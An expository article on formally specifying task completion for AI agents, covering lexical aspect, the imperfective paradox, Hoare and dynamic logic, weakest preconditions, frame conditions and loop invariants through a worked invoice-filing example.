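# Formal specification of task completion and goal satisfaction for AI agents

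## Working on a task and completing it

Formal specification of task completion means writing down, in a logical language, what must be true for an agent to have finished its task. An agent here is any system that acts step by step toward a goal, such as a robot, a planning program, or a language model that can open files and send messages. It satisfies its goal when the world becomes, or stays, the way the goal requires. Computer scientists took up the subject to prove that a program stops and produces the right result. Philosophers and linguists came to it by studying ordinary verbs and the difference between doing something and having done it.

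### The invoice task

Suppose a company tells an agent to file the three invoices in its inbox. Write *u* for the number of unfiled invoices in the inbox and *f* for the number the agent has filed. At the start *u* = 3 and *f* = 0. The agent can do three things:

- "file" lowers *u* by 1 and raises *f* by 1;
- "delete" lowers *u* by 1 and leaves *f* alone;
- "look" changes nothing.

Filing and deleting each require an invoice, so the agent can do either only while *u* is at least 1. This task is the example throughout.

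A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment that covers everything the specification mentions. Here a state is the pair (*u*, *f*), and the agent starts in (3, 0). The pair omits the senders, amounts and due dates in a real inbox, so no condition on *u* and *f* can require the agent to file the oldest invoice first.

An *action* takes the agent from one state to the next, and a *run* is the sequence of states and actions that an agent at work produces. One run of the invoice task goes like this:

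(3, 0) → file → (2, 1) → look → (2, 1) → file → (1, 2) → file → (0, 3)

Runs can also be endless. An agent that keeps looking at the inbox stays in (3, 0) forever and is never idle. A *trace* records a run as the list of facts true at each step, and the choice of facts determines which runs can be told apart. If the trace contains only the value of *u*, then an agent that files three times and an agent that deletes three times leave the same trace: 3, 2, 1, 0.

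Instructions often leave the next step open. "Clear the inbox, filing or deleting each invoice as you see fit" allows either (2, 1) or (2, 0) as the state after (3, 0). A procedure with more than one possible next state is *nondeterministic*. Nondeterminism can also come from the environment, as when the filing system sometimes rejects a document. If the agent can choose to file or delete each of three invoices, there are 2³ = 8 possible runs. All eight end with *u* = 0, but only one ends with *f* = 3, while three end with *f* = 2, three with *f* = 1, and one with *f* = 0. If the agent may also look any number of times between the other actions, there are infinitely many possible runs, and some never end.

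A *specification* is a formula that separates acceptable states or runs from unacceptable ones. The most common kind combines a *precondition*, which must hold before the procedure starts (here *u* = 3 and *f* = 0), with a *postcondition*, which must hold when it ends (here *u* = 0 and *f* = 3). From this start, *f* = 3 would be enough as the postcondition, since three filings empty the inbox, but *u* = 0 would not, because all eight runs meet it, including the one that destroys every invoice. Some requirements cannot be written as postconditions. For example, runs that satisfy "Look at each invoice before filing it" and runs that violate it can end in the same state, (0, 3), so this requirement has to be a condition on the whole run.

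### Pushing a cart and crossing a street

The everyday distinction between working on a task and completing it got its modern form from two philosophers, Zeno Vendler in 1957 and Anthony Kenny in 1963. Vendler sorted verbs by how the things they describe unfold in time. *Activities*, such as running or pushing a cart, go on for a while and have no built-in end. *Accomplishments*, such as crossing the street or building a house, also go on for a while, but toward an end that is "logically necessary to their being what they are" (Vendler, quoted in Filip 2021, *Lexical Aspect (Aktionsart)*). His other two classes were states, such as knowing, and achievements, such as reaching a summit, which happen at a single moment. The "achievement goals" of later sections are different, and reaching one can take any length of time. Kenny identified the verbs that lead to a goal by noting that they all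 fit the form "bringing it about that *p*". For example, crossing the street is bringing it about that one is on the other side. The *p* in Kenny's formula serves as a postcondition, and some semanticists have since analysed such verbs as programs.

In English, activities go with "for" and accomplishments with "in", which gives a simple test for telling them apart. For example, Sam pushed the cart for half an hour and drew a circle in ten minutes. "Sam pushed the cart in ten minutes" sounds wrong unless it means he took ten minutes to start, and "Sam drew a circle for ten minutes" sounds wrong unless he kept at it without finishing one, or drew circle after circle. Such repetition is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) gives the example of the pianist Maurizio Pollini, who "played Opus 111 for two weeks". Opus 111 is a Beethoven sonata of about 25 minutes,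 so the sentence must describe many performances. Each performance has an end, but the playing over the two weeks is an activity and could have gone on.

The test relies on a property of time intervals. Manfred Krifka's *The origins of telicity* (1998) gives the standard definition, in which a description has the *subinterval property* if, whenever it is true of a stretch of time, it is true of every part of that stretch. "Push a cart" has this property, but "eat an apple" does not. "Draw a circle" also lacks it, because if Sam took ten minutes to draw a circle, he did not draw it in the first five.

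Taken literally, the property is too strong, and Filip reports that linguists now dispute it for activities. For example, a hundredth of a second of walking doesn't contain a step, so it is hardly walking. A common fix is to apply the property only to subintervals that are long enough. The problem is minor in the invoice task because time is divided into whole actions, so the shortest period of work is one action.

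Filip objects that the classes belong at least to whole phrases, though Vendler wrote as if they belonged to verbs. All of Vendler's own accomplishments were phrases like "run a mile". The same verb can appear in both classes, since "drink wine" is an activity and "drink a bottle of wine" is an accomplishment. Krifka traced the difference to the noun. Two quantities of wine together are still wine, but no proper part of a bottle of wine is a bottle of wine, and the drinking takes on the structure of the thing drunk. The wording of an instruction to an agent matters for the same reason. "File invoices" describes an activity that could last as long as invoices keep coming, while "File the three invoices" has an end because it specifies how many to file.

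The shortest successful run is three filings in a row. It passes through four states and contains six stretches of work: three with one action, two with two actions, and one with all three. "The agent worked on the inbox" is true of all six stretches, while "The agent filed the three invoices" is true only of the whole run. Comparing different runs from the same start shows a similar pattern.

| Actions, starting from (3, 0) | Last state | "Worked on the inbox" | "Filed the three invoices" |
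|---|---|---|---|
| file, file, file | (0, 3) | true | true |
| file, file, then a crash | (1, 2) | true | false |
| delete, delete, delete | (0, 0) | true | false |
| look, look, look | (3, 0) | true | false |

### The imperfective paradox

If Sam was pushing a cart, then Sam pushed a cart, even if someone stopped him after a few yards. If Sam was crossing the street, it does not follow that he crossed it. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast in symbols, with PROG for the "-ing" form of a verb and ⊨ for "entails":

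PROG(run) ⊨ run

PROG(build a house) ⊭ build a house

The linguist David Dowty named this the *imperfective paradox* in 1979. An imperfective verb form presents an action as still under way ("was crossing"), while a perfective one presents it as a single whole ("crossed"). "Paradox" is slightly too strong a word, because, as Zucchi (2021) points out in *Progressive*, the problem is a hard question rather than a contradiction: how can "Mozart was finishing the Requiem" be true if there is no time at which "Mozart finished the Requiem" is true? Long before Dowty, Aristotle had noticed that someone who is seeing has already seen, whereas someone who is learning has not yet learnt.

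The difficulty shows up as soon as one tries to write down when such sentences are true. Zucchi sets out the most natural attempt, which goes back to work by Bennett and Partee in 1972:

- PROG φ is true at an interval *t* if φ is true at some interval that includes *t*.
- PAST φ is true at an interval *t* if φ is true at some interval before *t*.

"Mozart was finishing the Requiem" is PAST applied to PROG φ, where φ is Mozart's finishing the Requiem, including the final bar. If the sentence is true, the rule for PAST requires an earlier interval at which PROG φ is true, and the rule for PROG requires a longer interval around that one at which φ is true. "Mozart finished the Requiem" is therefore true at any time after the longer interval, although he died with the work incomplete. Under the same rules, if an agent was filing three invoices when it crashed in state (1, 2), it follows that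 it filed all three at some time.

Dowty's repair was to consider *inertia worlds*, which are all the ways the world might continue, given its history so far, if nothing out of the ordinary occurs. "Mary is building a house" is then true if she completes a house in every inertia world. If lightning strikes her down before she finishes, the actual world is not an inertia world, so the sentence remains true even though the house is never built. The analysis also works for activities. If Mary pushes a cart over a longer interval in the inertia worlds, then by the subinterval property she pushes it during the part that has already passed. The inertia worlds and the actual world are identical up to that point, so she pushes it in the actual world too.

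On this account, to be doing something is to be on course to finish it, but there are counterexamples. In Frank Vlach's case, Mary is crossing the street when a bus is a moment away from hitting her. In the normal course of events the bus hits her, so she reaches the far side in no inertia world, and yet she was crossing the street. Leaving the bus out of the relevant facts can answer this case, but it does not help with one from Andrea Bonomi that *Modeling progress* (Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal, 2022) discusses. A hundred boats set off in a race around the globe, and a few days later a spokesman announces that one hundred boats are circumnavigating the globe and that most of them will fail. The announcement is acceptable even though failure is the normal outcome.

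Dowty himself rejected the weaker condition that the event finish in at least one inertia world. A coin still in the air lands heads in half of the inertia worlds and tails in the other half, so "the coin is coming up heads" and "the coin is coming up tails" would both be true now, though nobody would assert either. The weaker condition is also still too strong for another of the cases in Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal. Benny starts an ultramarathon for which he has knowingly undertrained, is certain not to finish, and collapses near the 16-kilometre mark. Most of the people the two linguists asked accepted "I was running an ultramarathon" as true.

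Their own proposal does not rely on a forecast. A sentence like Benny's is true only if there is some plausible procedure for reaching the end in question and what has happened so far matches some such procedure up to that point. Benny was doing what a properly trained runner would have been doing at kilometre ten. A child at the beach who thinks she is digging a hole to China is not doing so, because there is no procedure for that.

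But intuitions about hopeless attempts vary. Zucchi describes a mediocre swimmer who sets out from Dover for Calais and sinks after an hour, and he treats "she was swimming across the Channel" as false. It is hard to find a difference between her and Benny that would justify opposite verdicts, except perhaps that Benny had entered a race. Nobody disputes the judgment about the boats, though, and that is enough to show that being under way differs from being likely to arrive.

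The matching idea also applies to the inbox. Suppose the agent is in (1, 2), and the last invoice is a damaged document that the filing system will refuse. The agent is still filing the three invoices, because a successful run also begins with two filings and a start on the third. Now suppose instead that it has deleted one invoice and is in (2, 0). No action raises *f* without lowering *u*, so *f* can never exceed 2, and no successful run passes through that state. The agent can keep working on the inbox, but it is no longer filing the three invoices. An honest progress report therefore excludes some failures, such as an earlier deletion, but not the damaged document.

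### What a formal account has to answer

To say that a task is complete, one needs to know which condition marks its end. Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal call this the *culmination condition*. Examples are that the cake exists, that the runner is at the end of the course, or that the door has gone from shut to open. Once the condition holds, the event is over. *A dependently-typed calculus of event telicity and culminativity* (2025) distinguishes whether a task has such a condition from whether anyone has met it. When John eats the soup, the soup supplies the endpoint, and he reaches it if he finishes the bowl. An activity has no endpoint, so it makes no sense to ask whether it culminated. If an agent is told only to "work on the inbox", nobody can say whether the task is done until someone supplies a condition. Several conditions are usually possible. *u* = 0 fits "clear the inbox" and *f*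 = 3 fits "file the three invoices", but a person in a hurry might use either phrase for the same wish. There is also a choice between a goal of doing something and a goal that something be the case. The second leaves open who files the invoices.

A finished run satisfies a condition if the condition holds in the run's last state. If a procedure allows many runs, the condition may hold at the end of every run or only some. For example, "File or delete each invoice" reaches *f* = 3 in one run out of eight, so success is possible but not guaranteed. Dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs, has separate operators for "after every run" and "after some run". Endless runs are harder to assess, because an agent that looks at the inbox forever never reaches a last state in which to check the condition.

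Whether an observer can tell that the task was completed depends on what they have access to. A manager who sees only the inbox sees *u* = 0 after either three filings or three deletions, so they cannot distinguish the two. An auditor who can also open the archive can confirm that *f* = 3. Neither can tell from the final state whether the agent looked at each invoice before filing it; for that they need the trace. A trace that breaks off at (1, 2) shows two filings but not whether a third will follow.

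## What dynamic logic says about the end of a program

In 1949 Alan Turing gave a talk in Cambridge on how to check a large routine. He wanted the programmer to write down definite assertions about the stored values at various points, so that a checker could verify them one at a time, and to show as well that the process comes to an end. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, follow the idea from there. Robert Floyd made it into a formal method in 1967 for programs drawn as flowcharts, with an assertion at the start for what the program may assume and another at the end for its result. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied the method to program text and introduced a notation for it. In its modern form, a *Hoare triple* {A} α {B} means that if A is true when the program α starts, then B is true when α completes. For example, with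 ∧ for "and" and a semicolon for "then":

{*u* = 3 ∧ *f* = 0} file; file; file {*u* = 0 ∧ *f* = 3}

A triple constrains a program only when the starting state meets the precondition. If the inbox holds four invoices, this triple allows any outcome. In *Dynamic Logic*, Harel, Kozen and Tiuryn call this the "garbage in, garbage out" philosophy, under which the program might as well loop forever or erase memory on such an input.

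Triples also cannot be negated or joined with "or", as Apt and Olderog point out, so no triple can express "this procedure might end well". The solution came from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*, students on a course that Vaughan Pratt was teaching suggested the connection to him. In *Semantical Considerations on Floyd-Hoare Logic* (1976), Pratt then worked out the mathematics underlying Hoare's kind of system independently of the system itself. Andrzej Salwicki had published a very similar "algorithmic logic" in 1970, but Pratt did not build on it. In 1979 Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner reduced Pratt's logic to its propositional core, *propositional dynamic logic* or PDL, the version used below.

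### Programs as relations between states

PDL has two kinds of expression, formulas and programs. A formula is true or false in a state. A program is a set of pairs of states (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a state in which the program can end if it starts in *x*. For example, the action "file" leads from (3, 0) to (2, 1), and "look" leads from every state back to itself.

PDL has no numbers, so it treats "*u* = 0" as a single statement with no internal structure, and the model lists the states in which it is true. Pratt's original dynamic logic is first-order and has variables and assignments, but the list is enough for a small inbox.

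Four constructions build larger programs out of smaller ones:

- *Sequence*, α;β, leads from *x* to *y* if α leads from *x* to some state *z* and β leads from *z* to *y*.
- *Choice*, α∪β, leads from *x* to *y* if α does or β does.
- *Test*, A?, leads from a state to itself if A is true there. Where A is false it leads nowhere.
- *Iteration*, α∗, leads from *x* to *y* if some finite number of repetitions of α does, including zero.

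The loop "while A do α" is an abbreviation for (A?;α)∗;¬A?, where ¬ means "not". For example, the loop "while *u* > 0 do file" can start in (3, 0). Iteration by itself allows any number of repetitions, but the test *u* > 0 rules out more than three here. The iteration (*u* > 0?; file)∗ therefore leads to (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), after zero, one, two and three repetitions. The closing test lets only the state with *u* = 0 through, so the whole loop leads from (3, 0) only to (0, 3).

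Two operators connect programs with formulas:

- [α]A ("box α, A") is true in a state if A is true in every state to which α leads from there.
- ⟨α⟩A ("diamond α, A") is true in a state if A is true in at least one state to which α leads from there.

Either operator can be defined in terms of the other, since ⟨α⟩A is equivalent to ¬[α]¬A. The Hoare triple {A} α {B} becomes the formula A → [α]B, where the arrow means "if … then". Unlike a triple, this formula can be part of a larger one.

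Let α be the program in which the agent can either file or delete at each of three steps. In (3, 0), [α](*u* = 0) is true, [α](*f* = 3) is false and ⟨α⟩(*f* = 3) is true. The eight possible runs end in only four different states, so α has four pairs that start from (3, 0). These pairs show which end states are possible, but not how many runs reach each one or by what route.

### The axioms and their cost

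For sequence, choice and test the axioms are short (↔ means "if and only if"):

[α;β]A ↔ [α][β]A

[α∪β]A ↔ [α]A ∧ [β]A

[A?]B ↔ (A → B)

By the axiom for sequence, a result is guaranteed after "α then β" just when β guarantees it from every state in which α can end. By the axiom for choice, a result is guaranteed after "α or β" just when both α and β guarantee it, so giving an agent discretion can make a result harder to guarantee. For example, an agent in (1, 2) that may file or delete doesn't guarantee *f* = 3, because deleting doesn't. The diamond operator expresses possibility, and a result is possible after "α or β" just when at least one of them can produce it: ⟨α∪β⟩A ↔ ⟨α⟩A ∨ ⟨β⟩A.

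The axioms are strong enough to derive Hoare's own rules. His rule of composition, for instance, joins {A} α {B} and {B} β {C} into {A} α;β {C}, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it in a few steps:

1. A → [α]B and B → [β]C are the two assumptions.
2. If B implies [β]C everywhere, then [α]B implies [α][β]C.
3. So A → [α][β]C.
4. By the axiom for sequence, A → [α;β]C.

With B as "*u* = 2 ∧ *f* = 1", this allows someone to check the first filing separately from the other two.

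Krister Segerberg proposed the full list in 1977. It adds the general rules of modal logic and two axioms for iteration, which the next section covers with the loop rules. Everything provable from the list is true in every state of every system. The converse, that everything true in every state of every system is provable from the list, was harder to prove. Segerberg found a flaw in his own proof early in 1978, and Rohit Parikh published what is considered the first correct proof that year.

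A computer can also decide whether a PDL formula is satisfiable, that is, true in some state of some system. Any satisfiable formula is true somewhere in a finite system whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length, so the search can stop once it has covered systems up to that size. Fischer and Ladner proved that the worst case takes exponential time, and Pratt found a method that needs no more than that, which makes the problem EXPTIME-complete. Checking a formula against one given finite system, such as the inbox with its handful of states, is easy because it doesn't require reasoning about all systems at once.

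If the conditions can contain any statement about addition and multiplication, no proof system can prove every true triple, because none can prove every truth of arithmetic. Apt and Olderog describe Stephen Cook's answer, which was to take the truths of arithmetic as given and ask whether the rules for programs are then enough to prove every true triple. They are enough for while programs, provided the language can express the intermediate conditions.

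### When a guarantee is empty

The program "while *u* > 0 do look" describes an agent that only looks at the inbox. From (3, 0), any number of looks leads back to (3, 0), where the closing test fails, so the agent looks forever and the program leads to no state. The formula [α](*f* = 3) requires *f* = 3 in every state to which α leads, and since there are no such states, it is true. The same reasoning applies to every postcondition, so [α](*f* = 0) is also true, and so is [α]false, even though no state could meet the postcondition false.

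This is why the theory distinguishes two kinds of correctness. A program is *partially correct* for a precondition and a postcondition if every run that starts in a state meeting the precondition either never ends or ends in a state meeting the postcondition. It is *totally correct* if it is partially correct and every run that starts in a state meeting the precondition ends. Hoare triples and boxes express partial correctness.

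Hoare wrote that his rules "give no basis for a proof that a program successfully terminates", and his own worked example illustrates this. The program divides *x* by *y* by starting with a remainder of *x* and subtracting *y* as long as the remainder is at least *y*. He proved, with no precondition, that the remainder is smaller than the divisor when the program ends. If *x* is 7 and *y* is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0, the remainder stays at 7, and the loop never ends. The remainder is never smaller than the divisor, but the theorem is still true because it applies only to runs that end.

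A program may also fail to finish because it runs out of storage or time on a particular machine, and a proof that covered this would depend on the machine. Hoare thought it was probably better in this case to prove only the weaker guarantee, that the result is correct if the program finishes, and to have the machine give a warning when it had to stop the program early. An agent with a fixed time budget can work the same way, provided that running out of time produces a warning rather than a report of success.

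The diamond has the opposite weakness. ⟨α⟩(*f* = 3) requires only that some run end with *f* = 3. The agent that only looks fails it, but "while *u* > 0 do (file ∪ delete)" satisfies it, even though that program can also end with every invoice destroyed. If each step of a program has only one possible outcome, there is only one run, so A → ⟨α⟩B is enough to express total correctness.

It is tempting to combine the two. [α](*f* = 3) would ensure that every ending is a good one, and ⟨α⟩true that there is an ending. Suppose, though, that the filing system sometimes rejects a document, so that the agent has to try again. A rejected attempt leaves the state as it was, exactly as a look does, so one attempt is the program file ∪ look, and the agent's whole procedure is:

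while *u* > 0 do (file ∪ look)

From (3, 0) this can end only in (0, 3), and it can end there. Both formulas are true. But the system can also reject every attempt, and then the run never ends.

The problem arises because dynamic logic represents a program by its pairs of starting and final states. An endless run has no final state, so it contributes no pair. The retrying program therefore has the same pairs as "while *u* > 0 do file", in which no attempt fails, and no formula built from boxes and diamonds can be true of one and false of the other. Checking the pairs for determinism would not distinguish them either, because each starting state has only one possible final state, even though each attempt in the retrying program has two possible outcomes. Harel and colleagues warn that it makes no sense to ask whether a nondeterministic program halts on a given input, since some runs from that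 input may halt and others not.

One way to rule out the endless run is to assume *fairness*. Under the weaker of the fairness assumptions that Apt and Olderog describe, an option that stays available from some point on is chosen again and again. In the endless run, filing is always available but never happens after some point, so the assumption excludes that run and the program ends. A probabilistic assumption has a similar effect. If each attempt fails independently half the time, the chance that *n* attempts in a row fail is 1/2ⁿ, so an endless run has probability zero. Both assumptions are claims about the filing system that need justification, and they are false if the system refuses a damaged document every time.

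### Two repairs

Edsger Dijkstra fixed this in 1975 by starting from the desired result and requiring termination. The *weakest precondition* wp(α, B) is the condition that is true in exactly those states from which α is certain to end with B true. It is "weakest" because any other precondition that guarantees this outcome implies it. The box is the *weakest liberal precondition*, which does not require α to end.

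The calculation works backwards through the program. For an assignment, one substitutes the new values into the postcondition. For a sequence, wp(α;β, B) is wp(α, wp(β, B)). Filing replaces *u* by *u* − 1 and *f* by *f* + 1 and needs *u* ≥ 1, so for three filings and the postcondition *u* = 0 ∧ *f* = 3 the steps are:

- before the third filing: *u* = 1 ∧ *f* = 2
- before the second filing: *u* = 2 ∧ *f* = 1
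- before the first filing: *u* = 3 ∧ *f* = 0

The last line is the precondition of the invoice task, here derived instead of assumed. If the postcondition is only *f* = 3, the result is *u* ≥ 3 ∧ *f* = 0, so three filings would also succeed from an inbox of ten invoices, with seven left over.

Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a loop by counting passes. H₀ is the set of states in which the loop stops at once with the postcondition true. H₁ contains H₀ and every state from which one pass is certain to land in H₀. H₂ is built from H₁ in the same way, and so on. The weakest precondition is true in any state that belongs to some H*ₖ*. For "while *u* > 0 do file" and the postcondition *f* = 3, with states written as (*u*, *f*), H₀ contains only (0, 3), H₁ adds (1, 2), H₂ adds (2, 1) and H₃ adds (3, 0), so the agent is certain to finish from (3, 0) within three passes.

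With the retrying program, an attempt from (1, 2) leads either to (0, 3) or back to (1, 2), which isn't in H₀. So H₁ and all later sets are no larger than H₀, and success is certain only from the state in which the work is already done.

The other repair keeps dynamic logic and adds an operator to it. In 1982 Robert Streett introduced the formula Δα, which is true in a state if an infinite sequence of states starts there in which α leads from each state to the next. PDL without the addition cannot express this. From Δ one can define a formula ∞(α), true when α has a run that never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the definition by cases, with π for a basic action:

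∞(π) and ∞(A?) are false

∞(α∪β) = ∞(α) ∨ ∞(β)

∞(α;β) = ∞(α) ∨ ⟨α⟩∞(β)

∞(α∗) = Δα ∨ ⟨α∗⟩∞(α)

The last line covers the two ways an iteration can go on forever. Either the agent makes infinitely many passes, or after finitely many it enters a pass that never ends. Total correctness then becomes A → (¬∞(α) ∧ [α]B).

Only the first way matters for the retrying program, because a single attempt always ends. The sequence (3, 0), (3, 0), (3, 0), … shows that Δ(*u* > 0?; (file ∪ look)) is true in (3, 0), so ∞ is true of the program. In "while *u* > 0 do file", each pass lowers *u*, so no infinite sequence exists and ∞ is false. The two programs have the same pairs but differ in ∞, because its definition depends on how a program is put together as well as on where it ends.

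The addition does not make the logic much harder to decide. Streett's method took triple exponential time, but Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla later reduced this to exponential time, the same complexity class as PDL.

The table evaluates the formulas in (3, 0) for the three faulty programs.

| Formula | while *u* > 0 do look | while *u* > 0 do (file ∪ delete) | while *u* > 0 do (file ∪ look) |
|---|---|---|---|
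| [α](*f* = 3) | true | false | true |
| ⟨α⟩(*f* = 3) | false | true | true |
| [α](*f* = 3) ∧ ⟨α⟩true | false | false | true |
| ¬∞(α) ∧ [α](*f* = 3) | false | false | false |
| wp(α, *f* = 3) | false | false | false |

All five formulas are true of "while *u* > 0 do file".

The last two rows agree in the table but can differ in other cases. If the agent runs "file; file; file" on an inbox with only two invoices, it files both and gets stuck. The program reaches no final state from (2, 0), so [α](*f* = 3) is vacuously true, and ¬∞(α) is true because the program contains no iteration. The program is totally correct under the definition with ∞, even though the agent filed only two invoices. The weakest precondition requires *u* ≥ 3 at the start, so it is false in (2, 0).

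Adding ⟨α⟩true to the formula handles this case but not every case. For example, an agent running "(file ∪ delete); *f* = 1?" from (3, 0) passes the test if it files and gets stuck there if it deletes. The formula is true despite the stuck run, because the other run finishes. PDL implements loops by using failed tests to discard wrong guesses about the number of repetitions, and the formula doesn't distinguish a discarded guess from an agent that stopped halfway. A specification of an agent's work therefore has to make getting stuck an explicit outcome, for instance by adding a state for it.

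### What must stay the same

None of this helps if the postcondition is wrong. Under either repair, "while *u* > 0 do delete" is totally correct for the postcondition *u* = 0, and only the stricter condition *f* = 3 excludes it.

But *u* and *f* don't describe everything in the office. Suppose the archive is already full with 40 older documents, and the agent makes room for each new invoice by throwing out an old document. It ends with *u* = 0, *f* = 3 and 37 older documents. The postcondition is true, but the company has lost three records that the specification didn't mention. The specification needs a *frame condition*, a statement of what must not change. If *a* is the number of older documents, requiring *a* = 40 is a start, but a careful auditor would also want them to be the same 40 documents with the same contents.

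In an example from Apt and Olderog, a program meant to add *x* and *y* can meet the postcondition *z* = *x* + *y* by setting all three variables to 0. The fix is to name the starting values *x*₀ and *y*₀ and require that *x* = *x*₀, *y* = *y*₀ and *z* = *x*₀ + *y*₀ at the end. Sorting also needs conditions that refer to the starting values. When Michael Foley and Hoare proved the Quicksort program correct in 1971, they required the result to be sorted, to be a rearrangement of the original items, and to leave everything outside the given range untouched. Without the last two conditions, a program could meet the specification by overwriting every item with 0.

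Instead of listing what must stay the same, one can list what may change. Carroll Morgan's notation for specifications puts the changeable variables in front of the two conditions. For the invoices it would read:

*u*, *f* : [*u* = 3 ∧ *f* = 0, *u* = 0 ∧ *f* = 3]

Everything else in the state has to keep its value, including things the author of the specification never thought of. This is safer than listing protected items, but it is often too strict. If filing an invoice also adds a line to a log or changes a folder's date, a specification that forbids those changes forbids every successful run. Someone therefore has to identify the harmless effects and permit them. The same difficulty arises in deciding how to penalise side effects for agents that learn from rewards.

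Frame conditions grow out of an older difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the *frame problem* in 1969. It arises in describing what actions do, before anyone asks which effects are acceptable. People take it for granted that an action leaves most facts unchanged, but a proof needs each of these assumptions written down as a premise. To prove that the older documents survive three filings, one needs the premise that filing leaves them alone: *a* = 40 → [file](*a* = 40). One needs similar premises for deleting and looking, and again for every other fact about the office. With 3 actions and 1,000 facts, there are up to 3,000 combinations, and in nearly all of them the action doesn't change the fact.

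The problem is manageable in ordinary programs because a program's text shows which variables it can change. *Separation logic*, a descendant of Hoare's system for programs that manipulate memory directly, lets one infer {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R} from {P} S {Q}, as long as S changes no variable that R mentions. Here P ∗ R means that P and R hold for separate parts of memory. A proof about the part of memory that S uses is therefore enough to show that whatever was true of the rest stays true. An agent that works with other people's software has no comparable text showing what its actions can change. Filing an invoice might trigger a payment, depending on how someone set up the accounting system.

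A frame condition on the last state can also miss damage that the agent later repairs. If the agent empties the archive, files the three invoices and then restores all 40 older documents from a backup, the run ends with *a* = 40, even though the older documents were missing from the archive for some minutes. Harel and colleagues note that dynamic logic is not well suited to reasoning about the intermediate states of a run. To forbid such temporary damage, the specification has to apply to the whole trace.

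## When a loop guarantees its result

Anyone can trace "while *u* > 0 do file" by hand for three invoices. For three thousand, or for an unknown number, a proof has to deal with the repetition itself. Let *g* be the condition at which a loop should stop. "While not *g* do α" is then short for:

(¬*g*?;α)∗;*g*?

The closing test *g*? is the loop's *exit test*. The bare iteration α∗ has no tests, so an agent running file∗ from (3, 0) can stop after filing one invoice, or none, and still have executed its program correctly.

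### Two axioms for repetition

Segerberg's list has two axioms for iteration. Docherty and Rowe (2019), in *A Non-wellfounded, Labelled Proof System for Propositional Dynamic Logic*, label them "fixed point" and "induction":

[α∗]A ↔ A ∧ [α][α∗]A

A ∧ [α∗](A → [α]A) → [α∗]A

By the fixed-point axiom, [α∗]A is true exactly when A is true now and [α∗]A is true again after one pass. Applying the axiom to its own right-hand side gives A ∧ [α]A ∧ [α][α][α∗]A, and so on. [α∗]A therefore implies that A is true after any number of passes, including zero. Because zero passes count, [file∗](*f* ≥ 1) is false in (3, 0), where nothing has been filed yet.

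The fixed-point axiom alone doesn't determine what [α∗]A means. Suppose α is "look", which changes nothing, and write X for [look∗]A. The axiom becomes X ↔ A ∧ X, which holds for any X that implies A, even one that is never true. Looking preserves A in every state, so by induction A also implies X, and X must be equivalent to A.

As in arithmetic, induction shows that if A is true at the start and every pass from a reachable state preserves it, then A is true after any number of passes. Proofs usually rely on the *loop invariance rule*, which derives A → [α∗]A from A → [α]A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this rule and the induction axiom are interchangeable. It also describes an alternative rule with infinitely many premises, one for each number of passes. No finite selection of those premises is enough, because "not finished after *n* passes" can be true for every *n*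 up to a million while the loop still finishes later. Proving that every pass preserves a condition therefore gives a guarantee about the next pass that watching a million passes does not.

### The exit test guarantees itself

The formula [while not *g* do α]*g* is true in every state of every system, whatever α is. The proof takes four steps:

1. *g* → *g* is a tautology.
2. By the axiom for tests, [*g*?]*g* is equivalent to *g* → *g*, so it is true everywhere.
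3. Whatever is true everywhere is true after any program, so [(¬*g*?;α)∗][*g*?]*g* is true everywhere.
4. By the axiom for sequence, this is the same as [(¬*g*?;α)∗;*g*?]*g*.

None of the steps depends on α. If *g* is *u* = 0, the loop guarantees an empty inbox on exit whether α is "file", "delete" or "throw out an old document from the archive". In the last case the inbox never changes. The agent throws out documents until none are left and then gets stuck, so the guarantee holds only because the loop never exits.

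Whether a procedure is any good therefore depends on whether the loop ends, whether its test is accurate, and what else holds at exit. The guarantee that *g* holds at exit is no evidence of a good procedure.

A stricter exit test doesn't avoid this work. "While not *f* = 3 do delete" guarantees *f* = 3 by the same four steps, but from (3, 0) the agent deletes three invoices and gets stuck because there is no fourth. When the exit test is the goal, any loop that ends has succeeded, so the only difficulty is showing that it ends. The agent also needs access to the archive to run this test, whereas it needs only the inbox to test *u* = 0.

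### Invariants and variants

An *invariant* is a condition that every pass through a loop preserves. If A is an invariant and is true at the start, both A and *g* are true at the exit. This is Hoare's rule for loops, and it follows from the axioms:

1. Assume A ∧ ¬*g* → [α]A, so a pass that starts with *g* false preserves A.
2. By the axioms for tests and sequence, A → [¬*g*?;α]A.
3. By the loop invariance rule, A → [(¬*g*?;α)∗]A.
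4. A implies *g* → (*g* ∧ A), which is equivalent to [*g*?](*g* ∧ A).
5. Steps 3 and 4 give A → [(¬*g*?;α)∗][*g*?](*g* ∧ A), and the axiom for sequence turns this into A → [while not *g* do α](*g* ∧ A).

For "while *u* > 0 do file", the invariant is *u* + *f* = 3. It is true at the start because 3 + 0 = 3. Filing replaces *u* by *u* − 1 and *f* by *f* + 1, and (*u* − 1) + (*f* + 1) = *u* + *f*, so every pass preserves the invariant. When the loop exits, *u* = 0 and *u* + *f* = 3, so *f* = 3.

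That proves partial correctness. Total correctness also requires a *variant*, a quantity that every pass lowers and that cannot keep falling forever. Here the variant is *u*, a whole number that never goes below 0. Each filing lowers it by 1, so the loop makes at most three passes. The agent can't get stuck either, because a pass begins only if *u* > 0, which means there is an invoice to file. With *n* in place of 3, the same argument proves *f* = *n* for an inbox of any size.

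If the agent deletes instead, *u* falls by 1 and *f* stays the same, so after one pass *u* + *f* = 2, which breaks the invariant. The variant is unaffected, so the loop still exits after the same number of passes. The deleting loop has its own invariant, *f* = 0, which proves that it always ends with nothing filed.

| Body of the loop | Does every pass keep *u* + *f* = 3? | Does every pass lower *u*? | Outcome from (3, 0) |
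|---|---|---|---|
| file | yes | yes | ends with *f* = 3 |
| delete | no | yes | ends with *f* = 0 |
| file ∪ delete | no | yes | ends with *f* anywhere from 0 to 3 |
| look | yes | no | never ends |
| file ∪ look | yes | no | ends with *f* = 3, or never ends |

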